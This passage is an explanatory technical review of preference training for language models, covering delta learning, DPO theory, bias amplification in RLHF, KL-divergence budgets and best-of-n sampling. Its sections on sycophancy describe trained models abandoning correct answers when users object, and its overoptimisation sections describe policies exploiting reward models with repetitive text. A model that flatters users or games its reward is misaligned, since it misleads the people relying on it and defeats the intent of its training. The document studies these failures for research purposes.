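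But Qwen 3B was weaker than the trained model only in some respects. It scored 63.1 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, where Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 31.2. It also led on six of the other ten benchmarks, and these seven account for about 85% of the total improvement. Learning from a better model could explain some of that improvement but not all of it, because the trained model overtook Qwen 3B on several of the seven. The trained model also rose from 71.3 to 78.6 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, even though Qwen 3B scored only 64.0.

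The researchers then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. The average score rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve. Improving the chosen responses also stopped helping once the model that wrote them was about as good as the one being trained. Responses from the much weaker Qwen 1.5B improved the score less than expected from their quality gap.

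Two pairings made the model worse than it was before training. Both used chosen responses from the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters. The rejected responses came from the 32-billion-parameter model in one pairing and the 14-billion-parameter model in the other. These pairings should have been among the best if the quality of the chosen responses alone determined the result.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression. Here a model is a vector θ, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and the true vector. Training a student to prefer the labels of teacher c to those of a worse teacher r moves it, on average, in the direction

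θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖.

The difference between c and r points partly towards the truth, because c is closer to it than r is, even if the student is better than both. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which do harm if they line up with the student's own. Random errors rarely line up in a space with many dimensions. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. It is uncertain whether language models' errors are random in this way, since models that learned from similar text may share them.

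### How the two findings fit together

The formula of Pan and colleagues allows the kind of improvement that Geng and colleagues observed. Suppose β = 1 and a prompt has three possible responses, ordered bad, middling and good. The chosen responses follow the distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so half are good.

| Reference model | Rejected responses | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) |
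| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.10, 0.26, 0.64) |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.02, 0.16, 0.82) |

In the first row, the rejected responses match the reference model and training returns the chosen distribution. In the second, the rejected responses are worse. The ratios of chosen to rejected are 0.4, 1 and 2.5, which add up to 3.9, so the good response gets 2.5/3.9, or 64%, compared with its 50% share of the chosen data. The third row starts from a model that already gives the good response 60% of the time. SFT on the chosen responses would pull that down towards 50%, but DPO raises it to 82%.

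A smaller β strengthens the effect. With β = 0.1, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments, even the policy in the first row gives the good response 99% of the time. The chosen data therefore set a ceiling only when β = 1 and the rejected responses match the reference.

The example assumes that the policy can take any probabilities, that there are enough pairs to reveal the true frequencies, and that training reaches the minimum of the loss. It also assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent, which holds if two models write them separately, as in delta learning, but not if a judge picks the better of two answers. For the two answers about South Africa's president, 88% of annotators choose the Ramaphosa answer and 12% reject it. The formula would give a reward gap of 4, twice the true gap of 2, because it does not account for one answer winning exactly when the other loses.

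The experiments are also easier to reconcile than the conclusions. Both groups found that widening the gap eventually stops helping much, and Pan and colleagues may have worked mostly with gaps that were already wide enough. Their reward scores and GPT-4o's ratings use different scales, so we can't check this directly. Many of UltraFeedback's original responses come from 2023 models such as Alpaca-7B, so the lower-ranked chosen responses may have been well below the level of the model being trained. Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters in that range.

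The penalties also differed. Geng and colleagues used a β of 5 or 10, but their loss divides each response's log-ratio by its length. For two responses of 700 tokens, this is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.007 to 0.014, roughly a tenth of the value Pan and colleagues used. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further in the direction the pairs indicate.

Better chosen responses are therefore the safer investment when the available answers are much better than the model's own, or when the existing chosen responses are much worse than the model's own. Once the model's answers are as good as those a developer can afford, the new answers may be useful only for their contrast with worse responses.

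### When both responses become less likely

DPO can make the chosen response less likely, and Kim and colleagues, in their work on sampling quality, show that the loss does little to prevent this. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, multiplying the probabilities of all the responses in the data by the same factor and spreading the remaining probability over other responses in any way leaves the loss unchanged. The compared responses could therefore together keep 90% of the probability or 1% with the same loss.

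In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, one training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as expected. But after a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses had become less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement. The researchers attribute this partly to responses being similar in meaning. A step that makes one pair's rejected response less likely does the same to similar texts, including some chosen responses in other pairs.

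The average probability of the chosen responses can fall even when the policy improves. In the second row of the three-response example, with β = 0.5 instead of 1, the probability of the good response rises to 84%. But the geometric average probability of the chosen responses falls from 33% to 23%, and that of the rejected ones falls to 8%. This happens because half of the chosen responses are bad or middling, and a better policy gives them less often.

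Displacement hurts when the lost probability goes to something worse than both responses. Geng and colleagues saw both likelihoods fall in the two pairings that used the 72-billion-parameter model and made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse. They suspect that both responses were much better than Tülu's own, so training moved it away from good behaviour. If both responses are worse than what the model normally writes, the same fall may do no harm or even help. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by preventing the fall. A drop in the chosen response's probability is therefore a poor warning sign on its own, and a developer who sees one has to check what the model now writes.

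### Labelling by model size

Delta learning replaces the judge with a rule that the larger model's response is better. For the Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, this rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 with labels from model size. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored lower on AlpacaEval 2, which Geng and colleagues attribute to length, since its answers were about 200 characters longer and the benchmark corrects for length.

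However, a larger model is not better at everything. Qwen 3B resisted 57.6% of attempts to trick it into harmful answers, while Qwen 1.5B resisted 71.1%. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer the larger model's responses lowered its resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1%, so the prompts may be partly responsible. But the size of the fall is consistent with the model also having learned the larger Qwen's weakness.

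Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, identify a more general risk. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. Suppose the larger model uses a feature such as bullet points with probability p₁ and the smaller one with probability p₂. Someone who guesses the chosen response from that feature alone, and tosses a coin if it doesn't separate the two, is right with probability

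½ + ½|p₁ − p₂|.

If the larger model's response is always the chosen one, and the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, then guessing that the response with bullet points was chosen is right 75% of the time, with ties guessed at random. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure. With many models, the one that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the rejected response, so the differences partly cancel.

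Curci and colleagues tested the effect by taking a dataset with responses from many models and labels from an AI judge, then regenerating the responses using one pair of models at a time. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other models also gained less from single-pair data, and about half of them got worse when trained on responses from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B.

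The chosen response was longer in 82% of the pairs from these two Qwen models, compared with 55% in the original data. Pairs from the OLMo2 models differed little in length but also worked badly. For answers to school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, could rank the chosen response above the rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

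During training, models also learned to order single-pair data correctly much more often than the original data, although their benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were learning the writers' habits instead of quality. But wider differences in real quality could also make the pairs easier to order, and the researchers did not test whether removing the stylistic differences improved results.

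They tested variety by drawing responses from nine models and using each model's benchmark scores to decide which response to prefer. This improved on the average single pair for three of four trained models. The gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B but stayed at about 0.1 for Mistral-7B. All the results remained well below those with the original judged data, so variety made up only part of the shortfall.

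These results conflict with one of Geng and colleagues' tests, in which training on responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's score from 50.0 to 55.0, while the full OLMo 2 preference data raised it to 54.8. One possible reason is that their chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens versus 777), so the model could not lower its loss just by writing more. Geng and colleagues also tuned the amount of data and the random seed. Delta learning can evidently match judged data, but a developer can't assume that every pairing of a larger and a smaller model will work.

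### How Olmo 3 used delta learning

The Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo 3 family of models with their full training data. The team that built them included Geng and several of his co-authors (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). For the version that reasons at length before answering, the team could not easily use a judge to compare responses from many models, because few open models published their reasoning.

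They therefore had Qwen3 32B write the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, for 200,000 prompts on subjects such as mathematics, code, science and safety. They filtered the chosen responses by topic and for text that revealed which model wrote them, but left the rejected ones unfiltered, reasoning that a wrong answer may provide a useful contrast. They also stopped training early because they had found that the amount of data made a large difference.

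One test compared DPO with imitation of the same chosen responses, starting from a 7-billion-parameter SFT model. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (wrote the chosen responses) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (wrote the rejected responses) | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same model after more SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| The same model after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

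More imitation lowered the score on every benchmark, while DPO raised the average by 2.6 points. The improvement was largest in mathematics and coding. The score on the 2025 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 58.8 to 66.3, but the IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

This is strong evidence that training on the contrast between responses can help even when imitating the preferred ones no longer does. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn from weak responses, because Qwen3 32B was much better than the model being trained. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 32B's responses were still worse than the examples Olmo 3 had already imitated. The test also didn't vary the model that generated the rejected responses, so it doesn't show whether the gap needed to be so wide.

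A second experiment tested whether DPO was still worthwhile before a final stage of reinforcement learning. DPO alone raised the average from 70.1 to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone raised it to 71.9, and using both raised it to 74.1. These figures come from single runs. The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when each had up to 32 attempts, which suggests that DPO did more than make the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

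For the version that answers directly, the team had more varied responses available and combined pairs labelled by model size with pairs labelled by an AI judge. They report that each kind added something the other lacked. They also included longer conversations and adjusted response lengths to encourage concise answers. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the MATH score from 74.4 to 86.6 and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 42.2% to 69.7%, but lowered the safety score from 92.1 to 88.9.

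The same pairs can help one model and harm another for reasons unrelated to their content. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts, on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, although the same recipe had not done this to an ordinary model. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts, which they had set up for the much larger training steps of earlier stages. When they switched those mechanisms off, DPO made the responses more helpful and preserved the model's reasoning.

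## How a small bias in the labels grows in the model

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random noise, which makes it easier for a reward model to learn a bias that annotators share. Suppose annotators pick the response with a bulleted list in 60% of comparisons between otherwise equal responses. With 100 such comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the preference might be chance. With 10,000, it is half a point, and a reward model will reliably learn to score lists higher.

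### From 60% of labels to nearly every response

A 60% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Since the optimal RLHF policy weights responses by e^(r/β), the odds of a response with a list over the same response without one grow by a factor of

e^(0.41/β) = 1.5^(1/β).

The table applies this to a reference model that uses a list in 20% of its responses.

| β | Growth in the odds of a list | Responses with a list | KL divergence due to lists (nats) |
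|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | – | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 27% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2.25-fold | 36% | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 58-fold | 94% | 1.28 |

A smaller β amplifies real quality in the same way, so a list cannot outweigh a quality gap larger than 0.41. But it does outweigh smaller gaps and decides between equally good responses. Biases also add up, so a response with three such features gains 1.22.

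Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For any feature, take the covariance, over the reference model's responses, between having the feature and the weight e^(r/β). The feature is more common under the optimal policy than under the reference model exactly when this covariance is positive, and the difference between the two rates is the covariance divided by the average weight.

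With weak optimisation, whether the model agrees with users more or less often depends on the average reward gap, which is an average of log-odds rather than win rates. Suppose responses that agree with the user win 55% of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the user is obviously wrong. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.28, so a little optimisation makes agreement rarer, even though agreeing responses are favoured in most comparisons.

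These calculations assume that the reward model fits the labels accurately and that training reaches its optimum. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, which limits how much the bias grows. An inaccurate reward model can make the bias larger or smaller.

### Length, formatting and jargon

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured both the length bias in MultiPref's labels and the change in the model's answer length after DPO. Responses with at least 1.5 times as many words as their partners won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). DPO lengthened the average answer by 96 tokens (33%) in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 68 tokens (22%) in one with 8 billion.

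Responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, won almost as often as longer responses, with log-odds of 0.98. Yet DPO raised the smaller model's use of Markdown only from 58% to 62% and the larger one's from 56% to 57%, which is within the variation between training runs. Even at β = 1, the formula predicts 79% and 77%. The two features often occur together, so part of the apparent preference for Markdown may be a preference for length. A bias in the labels therefore indicates how the model may change, but does not reliably predict it.

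Reward models can exaggerate a bias before policy training begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data used to train several popular reward models. When only one response was in list form, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.18.

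The researchers then made controlled pairs by having a language model rewrite responses to add one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. On 100 pairs per feature, they compared the choices of four reward models trained on the Skywork data with the majority choice of three people. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs. Across five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. Lists were an exception: people liked them about as much as the reward models did.

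### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's stated views when the user is wrong or needs to hear a qualification. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for its origin in three human preference datasets. An AI grader scored how much each response agreed with the user, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

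| Dataset | Chosen response agrees more | Equal | Chosen response agrees less | Growth in odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 35-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 37-fold |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 2.7-fold |

The last column applies the formula above to the pairs that were not tied. It is only an illustration, because the responses also differed in other ways. Still, the more agreeable response won 59% of these pairs in the first two datasets, close to the 60% in the example.

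Much of this preference is for agreeing with users when their claims are valid. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not generally train models to flatter, but add that a model could still learn to agree too broadly from data in which most claims are valid.

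Shapira and colleagues suggest that bias will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because labellers who share a prompt's misconception will prefer responses that confirm it. Chatbot Arena's high margin on invalid moral claims is consistent with this, but its users and procedures differ from those of the other datasets in many ways, and nobody has isolated the effect.

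Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of n responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts as n grew, and less common on the others. A single average for a dataset can hide this difference.

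#### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

The largest measured change comes from data in which no annotator chose the flattering answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the direct-answer version of Olmo 3 7B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

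About half of the DPO data were delta-learning pairs, in which a response from Qwen3 32B was labelled as better than one from Qwen3 0.6B. Qwen3 32B gave in to such objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller model. Training on these pairs alone raised Olmo's rate to 35%, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the paired models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the rate of the model trained on their responses.

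This fits Pan and colleagues' formula, in which DPO favours whatever is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. But the behaviour was missing from the data. Only 4% of the examples had several turns, and 11 contained a factual correction by the user, none of them with a sycophantic reply. The model apparently learned the behaviour from small differences spread over the whole dataset. SFT on the same chosen responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

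AI judges can introduce the same bias through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge reward agreement. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result shows that the mechanism exists but doesn't show that it is common.

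### Typical wording and the loss of variety

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators also favour text that sounds familiar. They write the learned reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x),

where α measures the preference for typical text. Putting this into the RLHF solution gives

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(x,y)/β).

If several responses are equally good, the policy raises their reference probabilities to a power greater than 1. This favours the most common response, such as the most familiar joke about coffee.

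To estimate α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer in which both responses had the same correctness rating. They obtained 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. When one response was one standard deviation more typical than the other, the odds that annotators rated it as more helpful were between 1.42 and 1.47, again a win rate of about 59%.

These values of α can't be put directly into the formula, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimated them from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of T tokens, the matching exponent is 1 + α/(βT). With α = 0.57, β = 0.1 and T = 100, that is about 1.06, whereas direct substitution gives 6.7. The measured preference therefore implies a much milder overall narrowing than direct substitution suggests, though the bias can still multiply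 the odds between two particular responses more than 30-fold.

Models lose variety during post-training. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, a score of how much responses to the same prompt differ in meaning fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO. Some of that fall came from SFT, which uses no preference labels. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of models and found that the "Think" line lost most of its variety in SFT and the "Instruct" line in DPO. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO made the Think model's answers slightly more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied for their task. Typicality bias is therefore one cause of lost variety, but its share is uncertain.

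Some of the lost variety can be recovered without retraining. Asking the DPO-trained Tülu model for five responses with their probabilities, instead of a single response, raised its score from 5.3% to about 15%.

### Correcting the data

The simplest correction is to balance the dataset so that a feature is equally common among chosen and rejected responses. Under Pan and colleagues' formula, the feature then no longer affects the trained policy if it is independent of everything else in the responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend balancing within groups of prompts, so that agreeing responses are not favoured where the user needs correcting, but they did not test this. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two methods that encourage variety. DivPO selects good but rare responses, and the other method gives unusual answers more weight in the loss.

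Developers can also add controlled pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for sycophancy, because the original models had not overvalued those features and every new pair taught the models to value the added feature less. Developers should check what people prefer before adding such pairs. The researchers did not train policies with the corrected reward models.

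Removing individual examples works badly when the bias is spread thinly across many of them. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 examples with a method that had worked for other unwanted behaviours, and it barely reduced sycophancy. Changing the source of the responses helped more. Pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 models increased sycophancy less than half as much as the full dataset did.

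### Correcting the reward or the loss

If developers can detect a feature, they can subtract a penalty from the reward of responses that have it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement with false claims from rising above the reference model's level. This penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing responses and the average over correcting ones, or zero if that value is negative. If agreement always adds 0.41 to the reward, the penalty is 0.41. The detector is hard to build because it must still work after the model has learned to score well on it.

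BA-DPO makes a similar correction without a reward model, by estimating the annotators' bias during training. Let m be the ordinary DPO margin between the chosen and rejected responses. The loss on one pair becomes

−log σ( m + b × d ),

where b is the annotator's bias towards a declared feature. The value of d is 1 if only the chosen response has the feature, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. Developers can estimate one b per annotator or a single b for everyone.

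Suppose the response with a list won 60 of 100 comparisons, all else being equal. At the start of ordinary DPO, every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the total push is 30 towards lists and 20 away from them. With b = 0.41, the pairs that lists won have a weight of σ(−0.41) = 0.4 and the pairs they lost have a weight of 0.6, so both pushes are 24 and they cancel.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and on a dataset with a planted bias. To plant the bias, they ended each response with a first name and simulated 60 annotators who favoured women's names by an average of about 1 in log-odds. The table gives results with a single b.

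| Feature | Model | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| Woman's name | Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Length in tokens (MultiPref) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 289 | 385 | 341 |
| Length in tokens (MultiPref) | Llama 3.1 8B | 310 | 378 | 344 |

Separate values for each annotator gave nearly the same policies, because the policy has no information about who voted. Group-DRO, a method for handling disagreement between groups, removed little of the planted bias because the groups shared most of it. R-DPO, which penalises length directly, removed 77–89% of the added length on MultiPref but made the models favour the shorter response too much. At its published strength, it shortened the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens and raised its use of Markdown to 70%. Correcting one feature can thus shift the pressure to another, and BA-DPO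 also leaves any undeclared bias in place.

It is impossible to tell from the labels how much of a shared preference is bias. Adding an amount c to the reward of every response with a list, and subtracting c from every annotator's b, leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. The votes are therefore equally consistent with lists being better and with annotators merely liking them. But the change multiplies the policy's odds of using a list by e^(c/β). By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature close to its rate in the reference model, including any bias already there. A developer can instead set a target, such as equal use of men's and women's names. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice, and the choice of which features to declare, normative.

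### When the bias is a real preference

The main objection to all these corrections is that people may want the feature. A longer answer is sometimes more complete, and typical wording is often easier to read. HelpSteer's pairs had equal ratings for correctness but not necessarily for clarity, so part of α may measure good writing. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found more emotional validation in the preferred responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice, but no greater acceptance of the user's framing. Someone with a personal problem may reasonably want that validation.

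Controlled pairs can partly answer this question, because they show whether people still choose the feature when little else differs. The results support the objection for lists but undermine it for jargon. Controlled pairs can't resolve cases where people like something that is bad for them, such as being told that a false belief is true.

Even if 60% of people really want lists, a policy that uses them 94% of the time serves the minority badly. Removing the preference from the reward would ignore the majority, so a larger β or a target rate for lists is the better remedy in that case.

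## What a divergence budget is and how it is measured

A developer can limit a policy's movement with a penalty or with a constraint. A penalty charges β units of reward for every nat of divergence, and the policy moves as far as the extra reward is worth the price. A constraint sets a maximum divergence K and charges nothing below it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) writes the constrained problem as

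maximise the average proxy reward, subject to an average KL(π ‖ π_ref) of at most K,

where both averages run over prompts.

The realised divergence is how far the policy has moved when training stops. Even a run with no penalty or constraint has one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set β to zero in most of their reinforcement learning experiments, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. PPO's limit on the size of each step slowed that growth but did not stop it.

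### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the reference model produces with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5. The reward model correctly scores the first response lowest, but it overrates the third.

At β = 1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e and e², which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives the new probabilities. The other rows follow in the same way.

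| β | Probabilities of the three responses | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.002, 0.05, 0.95 | 2.02 | 1.94 | 0.53 |

The proxy reward rises throughout the table. The true reward peaks at a divergence of about 0.9 nats and then falls, a pattern that also appears in experiments with real reward models. At first, most of the probability that moves comes from the worst response, so both rewards improve. Once that response has almost no probability left, further movement takes probability from the second response, which has the highest true reward.

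### How a constraint turns into a penalty

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to put a price on the constraint, called a Lagrange multiplier. Here that means maximising

average reward − β × (KL(π ‖ π_ref) − K).

For a fixed β, the term βK is constant and does not affect the choice of policy, so this is the RLHF objective again. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses this argument to prove that the constrained optimum is also the reference model reweighted exponentially by reward. The remaining step is to find the β at which the divergence equals K. In the example, a budget of 0.5 nats corresponds to β ≈ 0.77. A budget above 2.30 nats corresponds to β = 0, because even a policy that always gives the third response has a divergence of only log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats.

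The multiplier is also the rate at which proxy reward rises with a slightly larger budget. At K = 0.5, an extra 0.01 nats adds about 0.0077 to proxy reward. Between the rows for β = 1 and β = 0.5, the policy gains 0.68 of proxy reward per nat, and between β = 0.5 and β = 0.25 it gains 0.37. This rate doesn't predict changes in true reward, which falls between β = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

Because K limits an average over prompts, the policy can diverge much more on some prompts than on others. Suppose half of the prompts are like the example, and on the other half every response has the same proxy reward. With β = 0.5, the policy moves 1.06 nats on the first half and not at all on the second, for an average of 0.53. The budget goes to the prompts where proxy rewards differ most between responses, whether or not those differences reflect real differences in quality.

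### Why the same β gives different divergences

For small movements, the divergence of the optimal policy is approximately

V / (2β²),

where V is the variance of the proxy reward over the reference model's responses. Doubling the spread of the rewards therefore has about four times the effect on divergence. For larger movements the approximation fails, but the direction is the same. If the proxy rewards in the example were 0, 2 and 4, β = 1 would give 1.06 nats instead of 0.30.

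Random labelling errors shrink the reward gaps, as in Wu's experiment with reversed labels, so a noisier dataset produces less divergence at the same β. The divergence also depends on the reference model. If it gave the three responses with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, β = 1 would produce only 0.12 nats, because the better responses would start with little probability to multiply.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses. This removes differences in reward scale, the most obvious reason that the effect of a given β varies, but not the other reasons. Runs with the same β that differed only in random seed sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Policies trained on an artificial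 sentiment reward also still scored well below the best possible reward for their divergence after 2 million sampled responses, and longer training closed most of the gap.

### Controllers that adjust β

To make runs comparable, Ziegler and colleagues varied β during training to reach a chosen divergence. After each batch, their controller computes the relative error

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL,

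limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, β rises by 1%. At 12 nats or more it rises by 2%, the maximum, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. In the three-response example with a target of 0.5 nats, a controller that started at β = 1 would lower β towards 0.77.

Raising the penalty coefficient when the policy is over its divergence budget and lowering it when the policy is under budget is close to the textbook method for finding a Lagrange multiplier. *ControlVAE* (2020), which controls a KL term in variational autoencoders, shows that the gradient with respect to the multiplier is the gap between the target and the actual divergence. Each adjustment is therefore a small step toward solving the constrained problem.

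Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 6 nats when training a model to write descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text. A more recent controller, in *Pixelis* (2026), keeps the divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20 nats. It responds to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing, with weights of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10 respectively. The paper reports that this controller settles faster and overshoots less than one that responds only to the current error.

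A controller reacts only after the policy has moved, so it does not enforce a hard limit. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive β started to lose reward midway through training because the policy had moved so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward at a much higher divergence. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also used adaptive control but still had to exclude runs that finished above 20 nats, a level it associated with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

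### The divergence of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n changes the distribution of responses without training, so it has a divergence but no β. The usual figure is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation uses u, the share of the reference model's responses that have a lower proxy reward than the chosen response. For a single random response from the reference model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the chosen response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio under best-of-n, or log n + (n − 1) × the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

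| n | Standard figure (nats) | Actual divergence in the three-response example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.30 |

The figures differ because the derivation assumes that no two samples are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the standard formula gives only an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is therefore accurate for long responses, because each one is extremely improbable, but it can be badly wrong for short factual answers.

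Gao and colleagues used the formula to measure best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same scale. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of about 6 nats and best-of-60,000 about 10, while reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for a similar improvement in proxy reward. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how strongly different methods have optimised.

One reason is that a policy can diverge from the reference model in ways that do not affect the reward. If the reference model opens 5% of its responses with "Certainly", a policy that always does so adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, to its divergence without improving its answers. Two policies with the same divergence can also produce different mixtures of responses. In the example, best-of-16 has a true reward of 0.59, while the optimal RLHF policy with the same divergence of 1.62 nats has a true reward of 0.56.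 Their proxy rewards are nearly equal, at 1.81 and 1.82. Best-of-16 does better because it almost never gives the worst response.

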